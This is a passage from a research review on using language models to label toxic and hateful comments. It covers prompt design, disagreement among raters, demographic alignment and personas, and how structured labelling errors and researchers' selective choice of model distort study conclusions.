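
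People's labels also depend on the form of the question, but less than models' labels do. In an earlier experiment, raters labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task. The share of tweets given each label varied between versions, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The figures were 4.6 and 5.1 for models that, like the raters, weren't asked to state their confidence. The comparison is rough because the raters and the models were given different versions of the task. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7, so a pilot with raters is a poor guide to which form will work for a model.

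The models' average confidence in their offensive-language labels also fell by 6.6 points when the same tweets came in batches of six. Confidence scores predicted whether a model would repeat its label under another design better than they predicted whether a person would agree with it.

### Telling a model how to behave

Some researchers keep the question the same and change the instructions around it. Kotte compared four sets of instructions in the audit of tweets. The neutral prompt told the model that it was labelling text for a research dataset. The safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant, committed to avoiding harm and under evaluation for alignment with human values. The depersonalised prompt described the model as a deterministic text-classification function with no opinions. The step-by-step prompt let the model reason briefly before answering. For the hate-speech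 task, the instruction named the two possible labels without defining them, so the models had to apply their own definition of hate speech.

By the reference labels, 43.0% of the tweets were hateful. The models' estimates were:

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Depersonalised | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
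| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |

All three models flagged slightly fewer tweets with the safety prompt than with the neutral one, even though the safety prompt reminded them about harm. The depersonalised prompt lowered their flag rates further. This helped Mistral and Qwen a little, since they were flagging far too many tweets, but it made Zephyr underestimate the share of hateful tweets.

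Step-by-step reasoning had the largest effect on Mistral, removing about a third of its surplus. It also improved Zephyr's labels but made its prevalence estimate less accurate, so a researcher who chose the prompt with the most accurate estimate would have picked the one with worse labels. The share of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, and its false-positive rate fell slightly, from 23.9% to about 22%. The misses had been offsetting the false positives, so with fewer misses the estimate rose to 47.0%.

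A difference of two points is only ten tweets here, but the larger differences still show that no single instruction suited all three models.

### How far can rewording close the gap?

Rewording the question can bring the number of comments a model flags much closer to the raters' number, but it improves agreement on individual comments less. In the sample of 5,000 TikTok comments, the two-step question cut GPT-5.2's surplus of flags over the raters by about 70%, but the number of comments on which the model and the raters disagreed fell by only 28%, from about 1,200 to 870. This is the largest improvement from a change of prompt in these studies, and the narrower definition may have contributed as much to it as splitting the question into two steps.

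Improving the definition alone did less. In the Caltech study, adding the right definition reduced the number of errors by about 9%. Casanova and colleagues also tried DSPy, a program that searches for the most useful examples to put in a prompt, and gave it 100 labelled posts per dataset. Average accuracy was 80.2% with DSPy's examples alone, 82.0% with the right definition alone, and 81.5% with both.

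When the same model labelled the tweets under two of the twelve designs, which differed only in form, the median kappa between its two sets of labels was 0.76. The median kappa between a model and the raters' majority was 0.54, and even the best of the 84 combinations of model and design reached only 0.67. A model's labels under different designs thus tend to agree more with each other than with people's labels, as one would expect if the model applies its own standard of offensive language under every design.

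Some of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among people, who label differently even when they receive identical instructions. The TikTok raters had an average kappa of 0.47 with one another, slightly below GPT-5.2's 0.54 with the raters' labels under the two-step question. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the labels used to score GPT-5.2 came from a majority of raters and others from a single rater. But as long as raters disagree with one another, no prompt can make a model agree with all of them.

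## When a model and people disagree, who is right?

A false-positive rate counts a flag as the model's mistake whenever most raters rejected it. But the raters are sometimes wrong, and some comments have no single right label because careful people who fully understand them still disagree.

Different evidence would support each explanation. If the model is wrong, the comments that only it flags should tend to share some feature that has little to do with toxicity, and people who know more about the comments should still judge them non-toxic. If the raters are wrong, better-informed people should agree with the model, even when they don't know which label is the model's. If a comment has no right label, careful readers should keep disagreeing about it, however many a researcher asks.

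### Did the raters miss toxicity?

Claude Haiku 5.5 flags comments that contain "you" more often than crowd workers do, but it might be detecting real rudeness that they overlook. This is plausible because direct address tends to precede personal attacks in online discussions, and a rater who sees a comment alone may not realise it is aimed at anyone. Yue tested the idea in several ways.

The effect of "you" on Haiku's labels is slightly stronger for comments that nobody objected to, which make up about 73% of those with a non-toxic reference label. Haiku flags them about five times as often if they contain four or more second-person words as if they contain none, compared with about four times for non-toxic comments in general. The effect should be weaker on comments nobody objected to if Haiku were picking up mild toxicity that only a minority of raters noticed.

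The platform's moderators provide another check. Haiku flags non-toxic comments more often the deeper they are in a thread, largely because deeper replies are more likely to address someone. The rate rises by 1.02 percentage points per level of reply, and it still rises by 0.88 points among the 819,777 comments that no rater had objected to and the moderators had approved. This supports the same conclusion only indirectly, because the test measures depth rather than the word "you".

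Some of the evidence favours Haiku. Among comments with a non-toxic reference label, the share the platform rejected rose by 0.25 points per level of reply depth, and the share with at least one vote for an identity attack rose by 0.12 points. Deep replies may therefore be slightly more toxic than the majority labels suggest. But both increases are at most a quarter the size of Haiku's.

Haiku might also be more sensitive than the raters to the same quality they were judging. Yue calculated that if a hypothetical labeller responded only to how toxic people would find each comment, its false positives would rise by at most 0.24 points per level. Greater sensitivity therefore explains little of Haiku's pattern.

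Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Wikipedia talk pages and Reddit. Raters there had looked specifically for attacks or abuse, including attacks on the person addressed, so they were unlikely to overlook hostility just because it was directed at someone.

The evidence favours the raters on comments with "you". It is weaker for the roughly 40% of Haiku's over-flagged comments that contain no second-person word, where the raters could have missed more toxicity.

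### What raters see changes their answer

People's labels also depend on how much of the conversation they see. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers 10,000 Civil Comments posts, each with the comment before it, and compared their votes with the original ones. The share of news replies labelled toxic fell from 7.2% to 1.2%.

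"Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until the reader learns that it answers a question about a film's title. Context can also make a comment look worse. Of the raters who saw "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" on its own, 37% found it toxic, compared with 80% of those who also saw the comment it answered, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable."

The share of toxic votes fell for 24.3% of the posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Only 5.3% of the yes-or-no labels changed, but that removed most of the toxic labels because there were few to begin with. About 710 replies were toxic by the original votes and about 120 by the new ones. (At least 6% of the labels would have to change for the toxic share to drop from 7.2% to 1.2%, so Yue probably treated tied votes differently from Xenos and colleagues.)

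Part of the drop may still come from the change of raters. Xenos and colleagues chose workers with high accuracy scores from seven English-speaking countries, and these workers may have been more lenient. *Toxicity Detection* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a shift in the other direction. Two groups labelled 250 Wikipedia comments, and only one group saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. Context made nine comments look more toxic and four less toxic, a split that could easily arise by chance.

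The earlier study also found that raters tended to ignore the context when they saw several preceding comments. The researchers solved this by showing only one preceding comment and asking whether it was more or less toxic than the comment under review.

Raters who saw the preceding comment flagged fewer replies, while Haiku's false-positive rate on replies rose when it received the same context, so these results don't justify Haiku's over-flagging. They do weaken the criticism that models flag too little. At most a sixth of the toxic labels on these replies remained once raters could see the conversation. When a model fails to flag a reply that sounds toxic only in isolation, raters who had seen the whole exchange might well agree with the model.

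### Experts as referees

An expert can judge between a model and human annotators, provided the expert doesn't know whose labels are under review. In a study by Hakimi and colleagues, an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 106 comments (88.3%) and with Qwen3.5 on 91 (75.8%).

These figures also show whether the expert sided more often with the crowd or the model when the two disagreed. Every label was yes or no, so the expert had to agree with one of them. If no comment was in both the 14 and the 29, the expert sided with the crowd 29 times and with the model 14 times, about two to one. Any overlap would make the ratio more favourable to the crowd.

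The expert's support for the crowd depended on how united the crowd was:

| Crowd's votes | Comments | Expert agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Split | 39 | 71.8% |

Only three of the expert's 14 disagreements with the crowd were on comments the crowd had labelled unanimously. A unanimous label is therefore a fairly safe standard for judging a model, much safer than a majority label on a split comment.

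One expert and 120 comments are not much evidence, and Hakimi and colleagues report this comparison only for Qwen3.5, which flagged far more comments than GPT-5.2. The comments were responses to videos, but the expert saw only the text and noted that some comments were impossible to interpret without the videos.

Experts have also sided with a model over human annotators. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an audit of the crowd workers' labels in HateXplain. A classifier trained for the task, not a large language model, disagreed with the reference label on 597 of 1,922 posts. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection reviewed those posts and judged the human label problematic in 335 (56.1%). Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear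 target.

If the reviewers were right, at least 17% of the human labels in that test set were doubtful. But they knew the posts were in dispute, which may have led them to expect mistakes. They did not review a sample of the posts on which the classifier and the crowd agreed, so nobody knows whether doubtful labels were rarer there. A doubtful human label also doesn't make the classifier's label correct, since the dataset separates hate speech from offensive language and a post may fit neither category well.

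Other reviewers have found far fewer mistakes by raters. Hartmann and colleagues, for instance, judged that, for each moderation service, at most 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful. A stronger test would have experts label disputed and undisputed comments together, without knowing which were which.

### Comments that split the raters

When raters are divided, asking who is right may not make sense. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, studied how models label such cases, using 10,753 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by five trained raters. The raters were unanimous on 42% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%. Lu and colleagues chose this dataset partly because earlier research had attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in the tweets rather than careless labelling.

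They tested twelve models, all of them now several generations old. The table shows how often four of them matched the majority, and how often a member of the panel did:

| Labeller | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 92.6% | 76.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0% | 62.4% | 54.3% |
| One of the five raters | 100% | 80% | 60% |

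The last row follows from the votes, because three of the five raters are in the majority in a three-to-two split. Lu and colleagues describe a sharp decline in the models' accuracy on ambiguous tweets. But on tweets with a split vote, GPT-4o matched the majority about as often as one of the raters did. The comparison favours the rater, because the rater's own vote counted towards the majority. An accuracy of 60% on these tweets is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at the task.

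However, the models leaned towards "offensive". On average, they flagged 54% of the tweets that only two of the five raters had called offensive. Their overall accuracy implies that they flagged about 70% of those that three raters had called offensive. They were more likely to flag a tweet if more people objected to it, but in both groups the share of tweets they flagged was higher than the share of raters who objected.

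Lu and colleagues also call the models overconfident. To measure confidence, they asked for each label five times at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and took the share of "offensive" answers. They then calculated the squared error between this share and the share of raters who had called the tweet offensive. GPT-4o's error was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on those with a three-to-two split. A labeller that split its answers evenly on every three-to-two tweet would have had an error of only 0.01. But the models mostly gave the same answer each time, and even on these tweets the kappa between a model's repeated answers was above 0.75.

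The result shows that asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to find the comments on which people disagree. It doesn't necessarily show that the model is overconfident. The question was whether a tweet was offensive, not how many people would think so, and a person asked five times might also give the same answer each time.

Examples of disputed tweets can improve a model's labels. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on tweets with different levels of agreement, taking 1,800 from each level, and tested it on tweets it had not seen:

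| Training tweets | Accuracy, all tweets | Accuracy, three-to-two splits | Squared error, three-to-two splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 54.1% | 0.229 |
| Unanimous | 75.8% | 58.2% | 0.237 |
| Four to one | 77.0% | 59.7% | 0.229 |
| Three to two | 74.0% | 56.3% | 0.167 |
| All three levels | 84.2% | 64.4% | 0.215 |

Training only on tweets that split the raters three to two made the model's answers better reflect the raters' division, but it improved accuracy the least. Training on all three levels of agreement together gave the highest accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the mixture, but the combined set probably also contained three times as many tweets, so its size may explain part of the gain.

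Adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt had a smaller effect. When the prompt included one offensive and one non-offensive tweet from each of the unanimous and three-to-two groups, the model's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.9% overall and from 60.9% to 63.6% on three-to-two tweets. Its squared error on three-to-two tweets also rose slightly, from 0.192 to 0.202. The examples helped it predict the majority label, but not how close the vote would be.

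### Whose view does a model's label match?

If some comments have no single right label, a model's answer will match some people's views better than others'. Researchers have worried that models might favour the views of majority groups. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, using 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models judged the toxicity or offensiveness of online comments in three datasets and the politeness of emails in a fourth, using three prompts for each. The researchers then checked whether each label matched those of individual raters. They knew the raters' gender and education in all four datasets, and their race in three.

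Disagreement among the raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. Some of this effect is unavoidable, since no label can match both sides of a split vote. The choice of model and, to a lesser extent, the prompt also mattered, but neither had a consistent effect across datasets.

Demographic differences were small. After adjusting for the other factors, the estimated probability that a model agreed with one group over another was always between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity datasets. Within a dataset, the three models usually agreed more with the same groups, which suggests that the pattern came from the raters or the texts rather than any one model. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing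 particular groups is not a substantial concern.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Differences between men and women changed direction from one dataset to another, as did most differences between ethnic groups. But both models matched White raters better than Black raters throughout. These are GPT-4o mini's correlations with each group's average rating:

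| Dataset | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The correlations probably exaggerate the difference. In four of the five datasets, 4% to 13% of raters were Black. An average of fewer ratings is noisier, which lowers the correlation even if a model isn't biased. Comparing models with individual labels avoids this problem, and the gap is smaller. After Alipour and colleagues adjusted for how hard a text was to label, how sensitive each rater was and how much members of a group agreed, models had about 11% lower odds of matching a Black rater than a White one. A model that matched 60% of White raters' labels would therefore match about 57% of Black raters' labels.

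The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both found that a rater's group explains very little. In the study by Alipour and colleagues, gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.015, a measure of fit on which 0 means that the factors explain nothing. Adding the difficulty of the text and the other factors raised it to 0.213, although some of the increase came from including the human label itself.

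Brown and colleagues also combined all non-White raters into one group, so better agreement with Asian raters, for example, could have hidden worse agreement with Black raters. Their results therefore can't rule out the gap that Alipour and colleagues found. That gap is small for any one comment, but it is in the same direction in five datasets, so collecting more comments won't average it out.

### Estimating what a group thinks

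So far, the models have judged whether a comment is toxic. A researcher can instead ask what percentage of a group would find it toxic, a question that has a right answer even if there is none on whether the comment is toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people on this task.

In one study, people and several models estimated what percentage of women, men and non-binary people would call a comment toxic. At least 50 other people from the group in question had already given their own ratings of each of the 120 online comments, but the estimators saw none of these ratings. A single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower average error than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the percentage, while some models overestimated it.

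One model estimate for women was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own votes. This sounds more impressive than it is, because a yes-or-no vote is a very rough measure of what a group thinks. If a share f of the group finds a comment toxic, the expected squared error of averaging k votes is:

error = f(1 − f) ÷ k

Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic, and one randomly chosen woman's vote is used to estimate that share. Her vote is either 0 or 1, so the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Averaging four women's votes reduces it to about 0.05. A model would be as accurate as those four votes if its estimate were wrong by 23 percentage points, such as 53% instead of 30%.

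A model has to be more accurate to match human votes on comments that few people find toxic, which are the majority on a news site. If only 5% of a group finds a comment toxic, the model's estimate has to be within about 11 points of that figure to be as accurate as an estimate from four people's votes. The 120 test comments covered a balanced range of toxicity, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary corpus.

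Asking more people for their own votes keeps reducing the error, but rerunning the same model hardly helps because it mostly repeats its estimate, along with any error. A large enough panel will therefore always be more accurate than a model with a consistent bias.

Models also do worse on narrower groups. Amin and colleagues tested this on chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each. The error of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose steadily as the group became more specific, for instance from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. It was also generally higher for less common ethnic groups. Humans were significantly better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

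Letting a model reason before it estimated how many people would object to a text sometimes made the estimate worse, especially for non-binary people. The reasoning texts suggest that this happened because the models began to apply criteria for what counts as toxic instead of estimating how many people would object. When models label a corpus, they usually have to decide whether each text counts as toxic, so a model that estimates a group's opinion well may still give poor yes-or-no labels.

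### Answering as a member of a group

Some researchers give a model a persona by instructing it to answer as a person with a particular age, religion or other characteristics. The model could replace real raters only if it reproduced how they differ. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether it does on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which contains about 136,000 labels from some 8,000 people and records the characteristics of both the raters and the groups under attack.

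They first examined the human labels, comparing each group of raters who shared a characteristic against everyone else who had judged the same posts. Teenagers and young adults tended to label fewer posts hateful than other raters did, while middle-aged and older people labelled more. Religious people also labelled more posts hateful, and atheists fewer. Raters were not always more sensitive to hate against their own group. Of 29 characteristics, 16 showed a significant difference on posts about the rater's own group, and in six of those, the group's members labelled less hate than others did.

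Giorgi and colleagues then had Solar, an open model with about 11 billion parameters, relabel the whole dataset. For each label, the prompt described the person who had originally given it. The researchers compared 1,950 combinations of a rater's characteristic and a target's characteristic. Human labels differed significantly in 46% of them, but the model's labels differed in only 3.3%, so the personas barely changed its answers. Both sets had the same number of labels for the same posts, so a lack of data can't explain the difference.

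When the personas had an effect, it rarely resembled the differences between human groups. Only 36 combinations showed a significant difference for both people and the model. Giorgi and colleagues scored each combination from −1 to 1, with higher scores if the group labelled more hate than others when they disagreed. The correlation between the human and model scores was −0.105. With so few combinations, a weak relationship in either direction is possible, but a close match is very unlikely. Three other small models gave similar results.

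The personas may also have brought out stereotypes. Solar labelled much less hate against bisexual people when it answered as a Christian than under other personas. Religious human raters generally labelled more hate than others, though this may not hold for hate against bisexual people. One combination of rater and target did match, as both real and simulated men labelled more hate against gay people than other raters did.

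All four models were small and date from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may adopt personas more convincingly. But Brown and colleagues see little to gain from personas anyway, because the models they tested already agreed with different groups to a similar extent without one.

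## What do model labels do to research findings?

Most researchers who label comments are looking for patterns across many comments, such as whether discussions get nastier as they go on or whether one site is more toxic than another. Wrong labels don't always spoil such findings, and which comments are mislabelled often matters more than how many.

### Even errors and structured errors

Suppose a model has the same two error rates in both groups that a study compares. Its over-flagging adds about the same amount to each group, so most of it cancels when the researcher subtracts one flag rate from the other. With TPR for the share of toxic comments that the model catches, the formula for estimated prevalence gives:

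difference in flag rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in prevalence

Haiku flags 65.1% of toxic news comments and 18.8% of non-toxic ones. If these rates are the same in the groups being compared, a real difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 4.6 points. Errors that are equal across groups shrink a difference but can't reverse it, as long as the model flags toxic comments more readily than non-toxic ones. A smaller difference is harder to detect, but a larger sample can make up for that.

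Structured errors, whose rates differ between the groups being compared, are more dangerous. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a simple example with two groups of equal size. If a model scores one group δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low, its errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by δ. For example, a model might overestimate the share of toxic comments by two percentage points among one party's supporters and underestimate it by two points among another's. Its estimate of overall prevalence would be right, but it would add four points to the gap between the parties. A larger sample would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

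Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared the two kinds of error in a simulation. They imagined a researcher who uses a model to find side effects in 10,000 patient records and wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more of them than an older drug. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their regression:

| Simulated labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
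| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gave the best estimate. The other two were about equally accurate but wrong in opposite directions, and one of them made the new drug look much safer than it was. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to show that this can happen, so the simulation doesn't measure how often it does.

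Changing models partway through a study can also introduce structured errors, and Kotte warns that this could reverse the study's conclusion. In Kotte's audit, Mistral's estimate of the share of hateful tweets was 32 percentage points higher than Zephyr's. If a researcher labelled January's tweets with Zephyr and July's with Mistral, hate speech could appear to surge without any change in what people wrote.

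### Splitting a false trend into its parts

Yue derives an exact formula for what a labeller's errors do to a trend. The main example is reply depth: a comment that opens a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on. The trend is the slope of a straight line fitted to the labels, in percentage points of toxicity per reply level. It can be written as a weighted sum of the labels:

trend = Σ w × label, where w = (comment's depth − average depth) ÷ sum of squared differences from the average depth

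A toxic label on a deeper-than-average comment raises the slope, and one on a shallow comment lowers it. Let Z stand for the raters' labels and Y for the model's, with 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The difference between the two trends is then:

trend(Y) − trend(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × trend(Z) + Σ w(Y − FPR) over non-toxic comments + Σ w(Y − TPR) over toxic comments

The term with trend(Z) is the shrinkage from errors that are equally common at every depth. The sum over non-toxic comments is positive if the model wrongly flags deep comments more often than shallow ones, and close to zero if its false positive rate doesn't depend on depth. Similarly, the sum over toxic comments is positive if the model catches deep toxic comments more often than shallow ones, and close to zero if its detection rate doesn't depend on depth. Only these two sums can create a trend where none exists or reverse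 a real one. The formula also holds for other weighted sums of labels whose weights add up to zero, such as a difference between two groups.

A small example of Yue's shows how little it takes. Toxicity is 10% at every depth from 0 to 6, and all seven depths are equally common. A labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments everywhere, but its false-positive rate is 5% for opening comments and rises by one point per level:

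| | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, share of all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| Correct flags, share of all | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| False flags, share of all | 4.5% | 7.2% | 9.9% |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 15.2% | 17.9% |

The labeller's output shows a rise of 0.9 points per level when there is no trend. The rise is 0.9 rather than 1 because only nine tenths of the comments are non-toxic. The labeller's kappa is 0.58, higher than the 0.43 that a single human rater reaches on news comments, so an ordinary check against human labels would probably not reveal the problem.

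### A rise that the raters' labels don't show

Something very similar happens with real comments. On Yue's 1.25 million news comments, toxicity falls slightly with reply depth by the raters' labels but rises clearly by Haiku's. Haiku also changes findings about long threads and about toxic replies to toxic comments:

| Finding | Raters | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Change in toxicity per reply level | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |
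| Change in a thread's toxic share when its length doubles | +0.15 points | +1.93 points |
| The same for all comments under an article | +0.32 points | +1.43 points |
| Risk of a toxic reply after a toxic comment, relative to a non-toxic one | 2.39 | 1.80 |

A reply at the fifth level is 4.7 percentage points more likely to be toxic than an opening comment according to Haiku's labels, but 0.6 points less likely according to the raters' labels. Only 7.6% of comments in the corpus are toxic.

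According to the formula, errors that were equally common at every depth would have shrunk the raters' trend only from −0.12 to about −0.06, which is 6% of the total distortion of 1.05 points. False positives that become more common with depth account for 90% of the distortion. They increase because Haiku over-flags comments with "you", and deeper replies address someone more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down.

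Two further tests support this explanation. When Yue compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's trend no longer differed detectably from the raters'. When Yue replaced the second-person words in the 5% sample of articles with third-person ones, 67% of the distortion disappeared.

Several obvious remedies failed. In the same sample, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length increased the distortion by 0.83. Flagging only the comments Haiku rated highest, and matching the number that the raters had called toxic, still left a distortion of 0.39 points, enough to turn the slight fall found with the raters' labels into a rise.

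Other models also distort the trend, some less strongly. In Sonnet's labels, toxicity rises by 1.24 points per level. When the five open models were set to flag at the same rate as the raters, four distorted the trend by 0.18 to 0.26 points, and Gemma 3 did not distort it measurably.

Where the real trend is strong, Haiku's errors mostly shrink it. Raters' labels show hate speech falling by 2.52 points per reply level in one of the Reddit collections and by 1.95 on Gab. When Yue asked Haiku about hate speech, its labels showed falls of 1.19 and 1.01 points. In the news comments, toxicity hardly changes with reply level, so a modest bias is enough to outweigh the real trend.

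### Longer threads and toxic replies

With Haiku's labels, the toxic share of a thread rises by 1.93 points with each doubling of its length, almost 13 times the 0.15 points found with the raters' reference labels. Some of this difference comes from Haiku's strictness, because long threads contain more borderline comments, which a stricter person would also flag. When Yue used each comment's share of toxic votes to make the raters' labels as strict as Haiku's, the rise was 0.71 points. Strictness therefore leaves 1.22 of Haiku's 1.93 points unexplained.

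Researchers often treat toxic replies to toxic comments as a sign that toxicity is contagious. They measure this with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of replies to toxic comments that are toxic ÷ share of replies to non-toxic comments that are toxic

Haiku's ratio of 1.80 is lower than the raters' 2.39, but here strictness more than explains the gap. At Haiku's flag rate, the raters' votes give a ratio of only 1.60. The raters' ratio also depends on how many people label each comment. With only one rater per comment it falls to 1.63, because one person's mistakes weaken the link between a comment and its reply, just as evenly spread errors weaken a trend.

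On the 9,903 replies that new raters judged in context, showing the preceding comment raised the human ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 but lowered Haiku's from 1.46 to 1.24. Haiku was slightly less likely to flag a toxic reply if the comment before it was also toxic, perhaps because the reply looked milder by comparison. A researcher who added context to make Haiku's labels more realistic would therefore find less contagion, even though human labels made with the same context show more.

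### How often would a study reach a different conclusion?

A typical study has fewer than a million comments, so chance also affects its result. Yue drew 200 samples of each of several sizes, taking whole articles at a time, and tested each sample for a significant rise or fall in toxicity with reply depth. The table shows how often other labels led to a different verdict from the reference labels:

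| Comments in sample | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, different verdict | 70% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Haiku, opposite verdict | 7% | 11% | 35% | 48% |
| Single rater, different verdict | 18% | 15% | 29% | 37% |
| Reference labels show a significant trend | 20% | 17% | 35% | 48% |

In most of the smaller samples, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the reference labels showed no clear trend. In samples of 50,000 comments or more, Haiku's labels reversed the trend whenever the reference labels showed one. Labels from a single rater also changed the result fairly often, but they never reversed the trend.

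Model labels can also change which of two news sites appears more toxic. The archive covers 14 news sites with at least 1,000 comments each, which makes 91 pairs. The raters' labels clearly show which site is more toxic in 74 of these pairs, and Haiku's labels reverse the order in 16 of those 74.

### Why a high kappa leaves the trend open

A model with a kappa of 0.9 can still distort a trend, because kappa depends only on how many errors of each type the model makes, while a trend also depends on which comments it mislabels. Yue proves that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 and the same flag rate as the raters could produce any trend on these news comments from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, compared with −0.12 from the raters' own labels.

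At that kappa, the labeller would miss about 9% of the toxic comments and wrongly flag an equal number of others. Together, these errors would affect only about 1.4% of the corpus, with roughly 8,800 comments of each kind. The labels would show the steepest possible rise if all the misses were on the shallowest comments and all the false flags on the deepest, and the steepest fall if the reverse were true. At a kappa of 0.5, the range widens to between −3.02 and +7.12 points.

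These are worst cases, and real errors rarely follow such a regular pattern. On six of the seven sets of comments that Yue tested, labellers with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less. No labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a finding or produced a significant finding where the raters' labels showed none. But no model had a kappa above 0.33 on the news comments.

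Kappa was also a poor way to choose between models or prompts. When the models flagged at the same rate as the raters, Sonnet agreed with the raters most but distorted the trend most. Gemma agreed with them less, but its trend was close to theirs. Adding eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the distortion by 0.29 points.

Yang and Wang found the same problem outside toxicity research when they reanalysed a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American schoolchildren. The lessons had an estimated effect of 0.44 when trained people scored the children's essays, but between 0.19 and 0.35 when the scores came from one of eight models. The scores from gpt-oss-120B matched the human ones best, yet they gave a lower estimate than those from Gemma 3 27B. In a second reanalysis, of economic news on Russian state television, the direction of the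 result depended on the model. Some models' labels confirmed the original finding that officials tend to get credit for good news, while others suggested that officials tend to get blamed for bad news.

### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions across the social sciences. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended to get a particular result. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant.

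The study covered 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and news articles. Eighteen models, from small Llama and Gemma versions to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The study tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis, for example, was that tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. The researchers ran about 1.4 million regressions and compared each result with the one from human labels.

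A model's labels could produce a difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference that the human labels showed, or reverse it. The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

rate of wrong conclusions = (share of absent differences "found" + share of real differences missed + share of real differences reversed) ÷ 2

For GPT-4o, this is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) ÷ 2, or about 31%. The smallest Llama model reached 50%, hardly better than the 53% from labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

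A researcher could easily have manipulated the findings by reporting only the most convenient combination of model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one 94.4% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. The figures are this high partly because each task had around a hundred combinations, and only one had to give the wrong result. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced the first two figures to about 70%, so manipulation would still often have been possible.

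Three of the tasks concerned hate speech. For these, the rates of wrong conclusions were:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate, 3 possible labels | 26% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| Implicit hate, 6 possible labels | 34% | 36% | 35% | 57% |
| Target of the hate, 26 possible labels | 39% | 38% | 39% | 55% |

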